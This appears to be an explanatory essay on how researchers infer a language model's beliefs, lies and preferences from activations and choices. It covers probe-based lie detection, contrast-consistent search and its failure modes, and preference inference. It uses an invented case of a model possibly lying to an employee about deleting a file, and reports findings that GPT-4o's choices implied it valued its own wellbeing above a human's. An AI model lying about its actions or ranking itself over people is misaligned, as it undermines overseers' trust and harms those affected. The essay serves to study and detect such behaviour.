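# Inferring a model's internal states from its behaviour and activations: the assumptions needed

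## What can be observed in a model and why a further assumption is needed

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers and outside researchers often want to know more about a model than what it outputs. They ask whether it believes what it states, what it intends, or whether it represents some fact about the person using it. An internal state is whatever inside the model these questions are about, as distinct from the raw numbers the program computes.

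Researchers infer a model's internal states from signs such as its answers, choices, written reasons and patterns in its activations, because they can't observe the states directly. They know a state only as whatever fits a certain description, which Bertrand Russell called knowledge by description. Each inference from a sign to a state needs a premise linking the two, called the bridging assumption.

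### From text to numbers and back

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "I did not delete the file" is about six tokens. A fixed table gives each token a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model, and the lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Nearly all current language models use the transformer design, in which each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step mixes numbers from earlier tokens into each token's list, so the list for "file" comes to depend on which file the conversation was about. The feed-forward step then works on each token's list separately. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes this kind of step for a simple network as σ(Wx + b), which multiplies the list x by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and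 applies a simple function σ. The most common σ turns every negative number into zero. Training sets the weights and constants, which stay fixed while the model runs.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, another table of weights turns the latest token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities. The program picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

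### Directions and interventions

If a model's activations had only two numbers each, every activation would be a point on a sheet of paper, with (2, 1) lying two steps to the right and one step up. A direction is a fixed arrow on the same sheet, say d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. We score an activation along d by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For (2, 1) this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, and for (4, 2) it gives 4.0. The score measures only how far the point lies along the arrow, so a different activation, (0, 2.5), also scores 2.0.

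*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis that a model represents features of its input as almost perpendicular directions, which leaves room for more features than a layer has neurons. Because of this hypothesis, researchers look at directions in the activations and not only at single numbers. But if the directions are not exactly perpendicular, one feature can raise the score for another. Suppose one direction goes with lying and another with the topic of deleting things, and each unit along the topic direction adds 0.1 to the lying score. An activation 20 units along the topic direction then scores 2 for lying even when nobody has lied.

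An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation, after which the remaining layers run as usual. Adding 3 × d to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), and the score rises from 2.0 to 5.0. A researcher compares the output with and without the change to learn what the later layers do with that direction.

Anyone who has a model's weights can save every number the model computes as it processes a text. A model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers in each layer's activation produces 480,000 activation numbers per token, which a computer can easily store. Anyone with the weights can also run the text again and get exactly the same numbers, if they fix the random draws and the software and hardware settings that affect rounding. Neuroscientists, by contrast, can record only a small part of a brain and cannot repeat the same brain activity exactly.

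Finding out what a model believes is difficult even with a complete record of its activations, because the record contains only numbers for each layer and token, with no labels for beliefs. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal item that carries information, from its content, which is the outside condition the item stands for. A researcher can record every vehicle in a model without knowing the content of any of them.

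### A denial and a high score

In an invented example, a model is tidying a company's project folder by running commands, and a file goes missing. An employee asks the model whether it deleted the file, and it outputs "I did not delete the file." A researcher then computes the average score of the activations for that sentence along a direction d. She had found d earlier by instructing the same model to lie in some conversations and answer honestly in others, then subtracting the average honest activation from the average lying one. The denial scores 5, and in those earlier conversations scores above 4 were common among the lies and rare among the honest answers.

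The command log may show whether the model deleted the file, but not whether it lied when it denied doing so. On the usual philosophical account, as Williams and colleagues describe it, lying means stating a false claim that one does not believe, so a mistaken statement is not a lie. If a clean-up script that the model started deleted the file as a side effect, and nothing in the model represented the deletion, the denial would be false but honest. Williams and colleagues add that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs or make assertions at all. The researcher can avoid some of that dispute by claiming only that the model represented its denial as false while producing it.

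Even the modest claim is only one possible explanation of the score. If many of the lies she collected were denials of damage, then d partly tracks talk of deleting and destroying things, and an honest denial would score 5 too. The folder might also hold a short story about a clerk who lies to an auditor. With that story among the earlier tokens, the activations might carry information about the clerk's lying and none about the model's. Uncertainty could also produce the score. When a model is instructed to lie, its output conflicts with its information, and its activations may look much the same when its information about the file is itself conflicting.

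In their 2023 paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations, to tell true statements from false ones. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes often picked up features that merely correlated with truth in the training examples and did not generalise well to other material.

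Written out in full, the researcher's inference runs as follows.

- Observation: while the model produced "I did not delete the file", its activations scored 5 along d.
- Bridging assumption: whenever this model's activations score above 4 along d during a statement, the model represents that statement as false.
- Conclusion: the model represented "I did not delete the file" as false.

Anyone with the weights can check the observation. One could accept it and reject the bridging assumption without contradicting any of the recorded numbers. The earlier experiment supports something closer to the converse of that assumption, namely that this model usually scores above 4 when it lies on instruction. To reach the bridging assumption, the researcher has to reverse this and infer from a score above 4 that the model is lying.

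The philosopher of science Carl Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, examined the same step in physics. Someone sees iron filings cling to a metal bar and infers that the bar is a magnet. But the theory of magnetism contains no law that whatever holds iron filings is a magnet. The bar might be lead with glue on it, or it might rest on a board with a magnet hidden underneath. Hempel called the step from the filings to the magnet "theoretical ascent" and held that it is not deductive, even with the whole theory as an extra premise. Both alternatives have counterparts in the case of the file. The topic of deletion is like the glue, which holds the filings without any magnet present. The story about the clerk is more like the hidden magnet, because the model does represent a lie, but someone else's.

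### Hempel's bridge principles

Hempel divided the statements of a scientific theory into internal principles and bridge principles in a 1966 textbook (quoted in Craig 1990, *The Application of Physical Theories to Nature*). Internal principles describe the entities and processes that the theory posits and the laws they obey. Bridge principles relate those processes to phenomena that people can already describe without the theory. In the kinetic theory of gases, the laws of motion for molecules are internal principles. One of its bridge principles is that temperature, which anyone can read off a thermometer, rises in proportion to the molecules' average energy of motion. Older writing uses the term "correspondence rules" for much the same thing, and Lutz (2024) argues in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel's bridge principles do not differ from the correspondence rules of the view he said he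 had given up.

According to the course notes *Theories in Science*, Hempel held that a theory without bridge principles could not explain anything or be tested. For example, the internal principle "a model that sincerely states what it represents as false is lying" mentions no activation or particular output, so no transcript could conflict with it, and it cannot explain why the denial scored 5. Adding the researcher's bridging assumption gives a possible explanation for the score. The assumption can also be tested, because it is false if honest denials about deleted files also score 5.

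Hempel treats bridge principles as part of the theory, but Craig objects that theories often fail to supply the ones they need. The kinetic theory did not specify the structure of a particular gas's molecules, so it gave no definite value for the gas's heat capacity, the amount of heat needed to warm it by one degree. Physicists added hypotheses about the molecules, which gave conflicting predictions, and later measurements showed which hypothesis was right. A researcher studying a language model has less to work with, because no established theory of these systems contains a law connecting d with belief. She has to supply the link herself, and she can adjust it after seeing the results, by moving the threshold or averaging over other tokens. A link adjusted to fit one set of results needs to be tested on another.

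The link also depends on theory. *Theoretical Terms in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) points out that virtually every method of measuring temperature relies on the laws of thermodynamics; a gas thermometer, for instance, relies on the ideal gas law. Similarly, the direction d relies on the assumption that a model instructed to lie is in the same state as a model that lies unprompted. If that assumption is false, d may measure obedience to an unusual instruction.

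Freeborn uses "bridge principles" differently, to mean the stable mappings between a system's internal model and the part of the world it models. These include the way the system cuts text into tokens and turns its final numbers into predictions. In the file example, Freeborn's bridge principles would connect activations with the disk, whereas Hempel's would connect the researcher's score with the state of the model. Either link can hold without the other. For example, the model might accurately represent what is on the disk while d measures something unrelated to that representation. Freeborn also requires that his bridge principles run automatically as part of the system in use, which rules out a probe that an investigator trains afterwards.

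### Definitional, causal and statistical assumptions

"A high score means lying" could be a definition, a claim about causes or a claim about frequencies. Each reading needs different evidence and can be mistaken in different ways.

A definitional assumption treats the observable sign of a state as the meaning of the word for that state. Psychologists tried this with animals. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, discusses a definition by Edward Tolman and colleagues, on which "the rat expects food at this place" means that if the rat is hungry, has been trained on a certain path and is put on that path when it is blocked, and if one of the other paths points straight to the place, then the rat will run down that one. Hempel repeats an objection by Rudolf Carnap. In standard logic an "if … then" sentence counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so under this definition every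 rat that has not been put through the test expects food. Carnap proposed that the test should define the word only for rats that undergo it, and that the meaning should be left open for all others.

Defining lying as a score above 4 would make the researcher's conclusion certain but uninformative. A model that wrote an honest sentence after reading about the clerk would count as lying, and nobody could ask whether the score was misleading. Defining deception by behaviour has the same effect. One could say that a model deceives whenever it persistently gives misleading answers that users predictably misread, whatever goes on inside it. That rule may be sensible for some purposes, but Williams and colleagues observe that hoping to detect deception from a model's internals presupposes a richer notion of deception, in which internal states matter.

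Hempel noted that people who say a rat expects food are attributing to it a state that will cause it to run down the path. In the missing-file case, the corresponding causal assumption would be that representing its own statement as false causes the model's activations to move along d. Even if that is true, something else could produce the same high score. The state can also be present without its usual effect, just as a strong air current would stop two suspended magnets from lining up, so a low score doesn't show that the state is absent. Interventions test one part of such an assumption better than another. If the researcher raises the score and the model starts to treat true statements as false, she has learned how the direction affects later layers, but not what made the score high in the missing-file case.

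A statistical assumption is a claim about how often a sign and a state occur together in some set of cases, without any claim about why. How reliably the sign indicates the state depends heavily on how common the state is. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's denials are lies, and that 90 per cent of the lies and 5 per cent of the honest denials score above 4 along some direction in its activations. Among 10,000 denials there are then 100 lies, of which 90 score high, and 9,900 honest denials, of which 495 do. Only 90 of the 585 high scores, or about 15 per cent, come from lies. If half of all denials were lies and the error rates were the same, about 95 per cent of high scores would come from lies.

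Hempel thought that probabilities could not account for the glue and the air currents by counting them as exceptions. The theory of magnetism contains no figure for how often a bar that holds filings is a magnet, because how often glue or stray fields are present is not a fact about magnetism. Any such figure would itself hold only under a proviso, his term for the usually unstated assumption that nothing else is affecting the case. He thought the same of sentences that link psychological states with behaviour. The researcher's 15 per cent applies to this denial only if nothing relevant distinguishes it from the denials she counted, and the presence of a story about a lying clerk in the folder might well distinguish it.

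## Describing the state you are looking for

The researcher with the missing file wants to know whether a model represented its denial as false. She can't point to that state and name it, so she has to describe it and look for something in the model that fits the description. Philosophers studied the logic of such descriptions long before language models existed. In 2022, computer scientists used a very short description of truth to search for what a model knows, and the search went wrong in ways that this philosophical work helps explain.

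### Acquaintance and description

Bertrand Russell distinguished two ways of knowing a thing in *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description* (1911). We are acquainted with something when we are directly aware of it, as with a colour we see or a noise we hear. We know a thing by description when we know that exactly one thing has some property. For example, people know that the man with the iron mask existed and know many things about him, but not who he was. Russell held that we know other people's minds only by description.

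Someone can be acquainted with a thing and still know it only by description. A voter who has met every candidate has met the eventual winner, but before the count she knows the winner only as whoever gets the most votes. Similarly, a researcher who has saved all of a model's activations may have the numbers that encode a belief without knowing which ones they are.

The main criticisms in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* concern acquaintance. Someone looking at a hen with 48 speckles is directly aware of the experience but can't tell it from an experience of 47 speckles, so direct awareness may not give the certainty Russell wanted. His analysis of descriptions doesn't depend on that certainty.

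On this analysis, "the author of *Waverley* was a poet" means that one person wrote *Waverley*, nobody else did, and that person was a poet. Sir Walter Scott, who wrote the novel, does not appear in the analysis, which is why people could understand the sentence before they knew who the author was. In general, "the F is G" combines three claims:

- Something is F.
- Nothing else is F.
- That thing is G.

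In symbols, this is ∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx).

Suppose the researcher takes F to be "is a property of the activations that separates this model's lies from its honest answers", and G to be "was present during the denial". There may be nothing that is F, because the activations for lies and honest answers might not differ systematically. There may also be several things that are F. If the lies she collected were longer than the honest answers, a property that tracks length fits the description as well as one that tracks lying, so "the property" refers to neither.

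Exactly one thing might also be F without being what she meant. The model might have no property that tracks lying, so that only length separates her two sets. All three of Russell's claims can then be true while the researcher is still wrong about lying. She will find that out only from cases outside her collection, such as short lies in which the property she found is absent.

### Defining a state by its role

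Belief is hard to describe on its own, because what people do with a belief depends on what they want. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, built on work by Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap to describe several connected states at once. The method starts from a theory that uses some new words. Here is a small invented one about the model and the file, with B for believing that it deleted the file and C for wanting to avoid blame:

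- Reading a log entry that records the deletion puts the model in B.
- A warning that mistakes will count against it puts the model in C.
- When an employee asks about the file, the model denies the deletion if it is in both B and C, and admits it if it is in B but not C.

Ramsey replaced the new words with variables. The theory then becomes its Ramsey sentence: there are states x and y such that reading the log entry puts the model in x, the warning puts it in y, and the model denies the deletion when it is in both states and admits it when it is in x alone. This sentence contains no word for belief or desire, but it has the same consequences for log entries, warnings and answers as the original theory.

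Lewis added a uniqueness condition like Russell's: B and C are the first and second members of the only pair of states that fits the theory. The theory describes B and C partly in terms of each other, but the definitions aren't circular, because the Ramsey sentence introduces both states together. For a theory T with new terms t₁ to tₙ, the Ramsey sentence is ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ), and each tᵢ names the i-th member of the only sequence that satisfies T.

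The remaining words, such as "log entry" and "denies", must already have a meaning. Lewis called them old terms and allowed any word that people understood before the theory was introduced, whether or not it describes an observation. He kept their meanings fixed. This matters because a description of pure structure fits almost any large enough collection of things, an objection the mathematician Max Newman made to Russell in 1928.

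If nothing fits the theory, its terms name nothing, as with "phlogiston", though Lewis allowed that terms can name something that comes close enough to fitting. If several things fit, Carnap's version lets the terms name one of them but leaves open which. Lewis objected that any choice would be arbitrary, so he counted such a theory as false and held that its terms name nothing.

Several states could easily fit the small theory above. Suppose every log entry that records the deletion contains the word "deleted". A state that only registers that word would then fit the role of B as well as any belief does. The researcher could add to the theory that an entry with the word "removed" also puts the model in B. As Lewis pointed out, strengthening a theory this way makes it less likely that several things fit, but more likely that nothing does. If the model responds to "removed" only occasionally,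 it may have no state that fits the longer theory.

### Whether the link follows from the definition

According to Lewis, most philosophers thought that reducing one theory to another required bridge laws, much like Hempel's bridge principles, and that scientists had to posit these laws as separate hypotheses. A scientist would accept such a law if it made the whole body of theory simpler or more systematic. Lewis argued that the law can instead follow from a definition. Suppose that research on the model's layers establishes two things:

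- Activation patterns p and q play the roles of B and C.
- No other pair of states plays those roles.

B is defined as the first member of the only pair that plays the roles, so B is p. Anyone who accepts the definition and both findings has to accept this, whether it makes their theory simpler or more complicated. In Lewis's example from biology, a theory introduces some hormones only as the substances that certain cells secrete and that regulate certain reactions. If biochemists find that one set of compounds, and nothing else, does all this, they have found out what the hormones are.

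But scientists may know that p fits without knowing that nothing else does. Lewis granted that they must then assume that nothing else fits in order to make the reduction, which amounts to positing the bridge law. Researchers who study language models are usually in this position. Lewis expected ordinary machines to be easier, because only states such as the positions of moving parts, currents and voltages affect what they do. In a language model, any function of thousands of activation numbers is a candidate, and many such functions may fit one short description. The researcher therefore still needs a bridging assumption, but Lewis's method divides it into parts that she can examine: that the theory captures what she means by belief, that p fits the theory, and that nothing else does.

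### Propositions and attitudes

In a 1974 essay, Lewis imagined starting with only the physical facts about a man named Karl and working out what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the same project for AI systems, starting from computational facts such as a network's weights, activations, inputs and outputs. He calls the long-term goal thought logging. A thought logger would list a system's attitudes as they change, such as the goal of winning a game of chess and a probability of 0.8 that it will win if it moves its queen to f8.

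A description of the state has to cover both a proposition and the attitude the system takes to it. A list of active concepts doesn't specify the proposition. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The attitude matters because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has starting a war as its goal.

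Chalmers finds that most theories of what a state represents use two kinds of principle. Under information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. For example, certain neurons fire when an edge with a particular orientation is in view. Under use principles, what a state represents depends on its effects. For example, a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This principle describes desire in terms of belief, much as the small theory about the file does. Chalmers notes that information principles work less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use principles often don't settle exactly what a state represents. Nobody has a complete theory that could serve as Lewis's T.

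Many philosophers also hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. If so, activations alone would not determine it. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings, or describing only the part of the content that depends on the system itself. He proposes a broader notion of attitude to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. This notion applies even to a thermostat, which represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

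### Four requirements for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe belief in a way that researchers can test more directly. They require a representation to have accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each to some degree, before it counts as a belief. They accept that a model may contain no representation that meets these requirements well enough.

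A candidate is accurate if it mostly agrees with the facts on questions where the model should know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but that is much harder to test. Even accuracy can be tested only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners.

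You can test a candidate for coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent candidate must not count both "even" and "odd" as true. It must also classify a sentence and its paraphrase the same way, and it must extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

A candidate has uniformity if researchers can read it in the same way for every subject. A direction fails this requirement if, for example, high scores go with truth in sentences about cities but with falsehood in sentences about numbers. A candidate meets the use requirement if the model relies on it to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein include this requirement because, on most accounts of belief, beliefs guide action. Without it, researchers might choose information that is present in the activations but doesn't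 affect what the model does.

In Lewis's terms, accuracy relates the state to the world, and use relates it to the model's output. Coherence only relates how the state classifies one sentence to how it classifies others.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find a model's knowledge even when the model outputs falsehoods and people can't supply the correct answers. They searched using only a form of coherence, that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They expected few other features in a model to follow that pattern.

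Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, starts from yes-no questions. The researcher writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". These texts are x⁺ and x⁻. She runs the model on both and saves an activation for each, usually from the last token. The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, she subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A probe then turns each adjusted activation a into a number between 0 and 1:

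p(x) = σ(θ · a + b)

Here θ is a direction, b is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the probabilities for "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. A probe could do this by assigning 0.5 to every answer, so the confidence term, on the right, adds a penalty unless at least one of the two numbers is close to 0. A pair with p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair with both at 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. To answer a question, the researcher averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For the pair 0.9 and 0.2, this gives 0.85, which counts as "Yes".

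The loss does not determine which side of the probe means true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They also described a way to choose the labelling without known answers. If two statements fall on opposite sides, exactly one is true, so joining them with "and" should give a false statement and joining them with "or" should give a true one.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hänni describes CCS as an application of Ramsey's method. The theory has only two sentences: a proposition and its negation have opposite "truthiness", and one of the two is firmly true. CCS replaces "truthiness" with a variable and searches the model for whatever comes closest to making both sentences true. The loss measures how far it falls short. Hänni suspects that some convoluted property will always fit a theory like this very well, and suggests searching only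 among the features that a model has learned to use in its own computation. CCS searches all directions in a layer, and Hänni notes that many of these won't be such features.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets but left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the data. For the other five, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own outputs and 83.7 per cent for a classifier trained on the correct answers. A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others with different subjects and answer labels, which is evidence for uniformity.

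They also put absurd answers before the questions, hoping to make the models output answers that they represented internally as false. The output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly from 82.1 to 83.8. But correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so it isn't clear that the model was imitating errors. Burns and colleagues did not test any model that was actively lying.

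### Arbitrary features fit the same description

The expectation that few other features follow the pattern plays the part of Lewis's uniqueness claim. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss gives no support to it. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and take a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two terms of the loss are then:

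- Consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- Confidence: [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to every question is h. For example, h could be 1 when a question contains a digit and 0 otherwise.

| Question | Correct answer | h | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
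| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in Germany? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 7 larger than 2? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

This digit detector gets two of the four questions right, even if someone swaps the labels. Both it and a probe that tracked truth perfectly would have a loss of zero, so we can't use the loss to distinguish them.

A second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. For any probe and any set of answers you would like it to give, you can subtract both of the probe's numbers from 1 wherever its answer differs from yours, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. In this example, the consistency term stays at 0.01, but the original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it measures closeness to 0 but not to 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for that asymmetry and replaced the term with the square of the smallest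 of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). With this correction, the two terms add up to 0.02 both before and after the change.

These proofs show that the unwanted probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one, they used film reviews that CCS could sort into positive and negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the texts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the level of guessing. A substantial number of the 50 training runs, which differed only in the probe's starting values, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

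In a more realistic version, they randomly inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but did well on other topics.

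The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's explicit opinion several times to get a clear result. A classifier trained on the correct answers worked well in all the experiments. The activations therefore still contained the information the researchers wanted, but the description did not single it out.

Consistency may not explain the original successes of CCS. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which data vary most. When Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between paired activations, without any consistency condition, it reached 70.1 per cent accuracy, close to the 71.2 per cent for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that such methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. With ordinary film reviews, that feature is often the correct answer.

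"Alice's opinion" is itself only a description, and Farquhar and colleagues caution that something else may fit it. In the version that states her opinion explicitly, the probe might detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" after "Alice thinks it is" matches the one at the end of the text. That would produce the same results even if the model had no representation of what Alice thinks.

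### Replies and later methods

Burns argued in a separate post that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues replied that a model trained to predict internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Neither side based its argument on a count of such features, but the experiments with Alice show that a search for the model's knowledge can find at least some of the other features instead.

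Another response is to add conditions to the description. Hänni proposes requiring coherence under all the rules of logic, or all the laws of probability, instead of under negation alone. Farquhar and colleagues expect richer conditions to exclude crude rivals such as "Banana" and "Shed", but not the beliefs of other agents. Herrmann and Levinstein list "true at world *w*", where *w* is any possible world, among the properties that satisfy coherence. What is true in any possible world obeys every law of logic, so adding more such laws cannot single out what is true in the actual world.

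Hänni also mentions adding statements with known answers, such as "2 + 2 = 4". These would help only if the rivals disagreed about them, and Alice presumably accepts that 2 + 2 = 4. Searches for a model's preferences have the same difficulty. Hänni notes that ranking gambles by the expected value of any quantity satisfies the usual axioms for rational preference, whether or not the model cares about that quantity.

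*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to how strongly features stand out. Subtracting the averages in CCS removes the wording difference, which is the most salient difference between the paired texts, and the method then assumes that the next most salient is knowledge. "Banana" and "Shed" break that assumption. One remedy is to cluster the activations and subtract the averages within each cluster. Among the texts that end in "Banana", those labelled "positive" all share the same value of the distracting feature, so subtracting their average removes it. But this doesn't remove a feature that varies within the clusters just as truth does, such as what a mostly well-informed character believes.

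Researchers can test any such description by adding an alternative that might also fit it and that they control, as Farquhar and colleagues did. In the case of the missing file, the researcher could add a sentence to each conversation in which an auditor says that the file is gone or that it is still there, with the answer chosen at random. If her method then predicts the auditor's opinion better than it predicts what happened to the file, it has not found what the model itself represents as true. If the method passes, she has ruled out the auditor's opinion but not the beliefs of anyone else the model might represent.

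## Inferring states from choices and answers

Many people who use a language model can see its choices and answers but not its weights or activations. Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, and researchers have tried the same with language models. But a choice depends both on what an agent wants and on how it turns wants into actions, and an observer sees only the choice.

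### Three explanations of one choice

Someone offers an agent tea or coffee, and it takes the tea. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide such an agent into two parts. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, which is higher the more the agent wants that action. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human preferences, but their proofs don't depend on the agent being human. At least three pairs fit the choice of tea:

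| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Predicted choice | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Always picks tea | 0 | 0 | Tea | Neither |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their first theorem that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward. For example, a planner that always picks tea would do so even if the reward function strongly favoured coffee.

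Watching the agent for longer doesn't rule out any of the three explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. All three still fit if we assign the reward of 1 or −1 to whatever the agent does in each situation, and let the planner that ignores rewards list those actions.

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs above need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, which puts them all close to the minimum. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so an agent's true reward function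 and its opposite are about equally simple. These results assume a programming language in which such operations take little code.

The correct pair for a real person is probably much longer. It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct pair is longer but don't prove it. If they are right, a preference for simplicity counts against the correct pair.

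To infer what the agent wants, we need an assumption about the planner or the reward that doesn't come from observing the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. If we assume that the agent picks whatever it wants most, we can conclude from its choosing tea that it wants tea. A common weaker assumption is that the agent picks each option with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the option's reward, so that it makes random mistakes but makes worse ones less often. If such an agent chooses between two drinks and takes tea nine times out of ten, its reward for tea is higher than its reward for the other drink by ln 9, or about 2.2.

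The weaker assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. An agent that always takes the nearest cup will seem to prefer whatever is in it. People constantly judge what others want and often agree in these judgments, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions, though these may not apply to a language model.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred the values of 23 language models from their choices among 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually ran each prompt ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They kept choosing new pairs whose order was still unclear, rather than comparing every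 possible pair.

They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses it. In their method, the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

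This formula contains a normative assumption, that the model tends to pick whichever outcome it values more. Someone could reverse the sign of every μ, assume that the model tends to pick what it values less, and predict the same choices.

The fitted utilities described the larger models well. The researchers tested for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the rate fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

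Some of the values were disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers calculated the exchange rate between lives rather than asking the model for it. They fitted a curve for each country to the utilities of different numbers of lives, then found which numbers had equal utility.

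Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. Their results rule out mostly random choices. But ranking outcomes by any single quantity, such as how cheerful they sound, would also produce choices without cycles. The open questions are better evidence because they ask for a different kind of answer, although naming a painting is very different from acting to save one.

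### Order, wording and context

Critics object that such choices may depend more on the test than on the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys of models' cultural values. These surveys assume that the measured values belong to the model and are not an artefact of the survey's design, an assumption the paper calls stability. Khan et al. found significant limitations in the surveys and called for systematic robustness checks.

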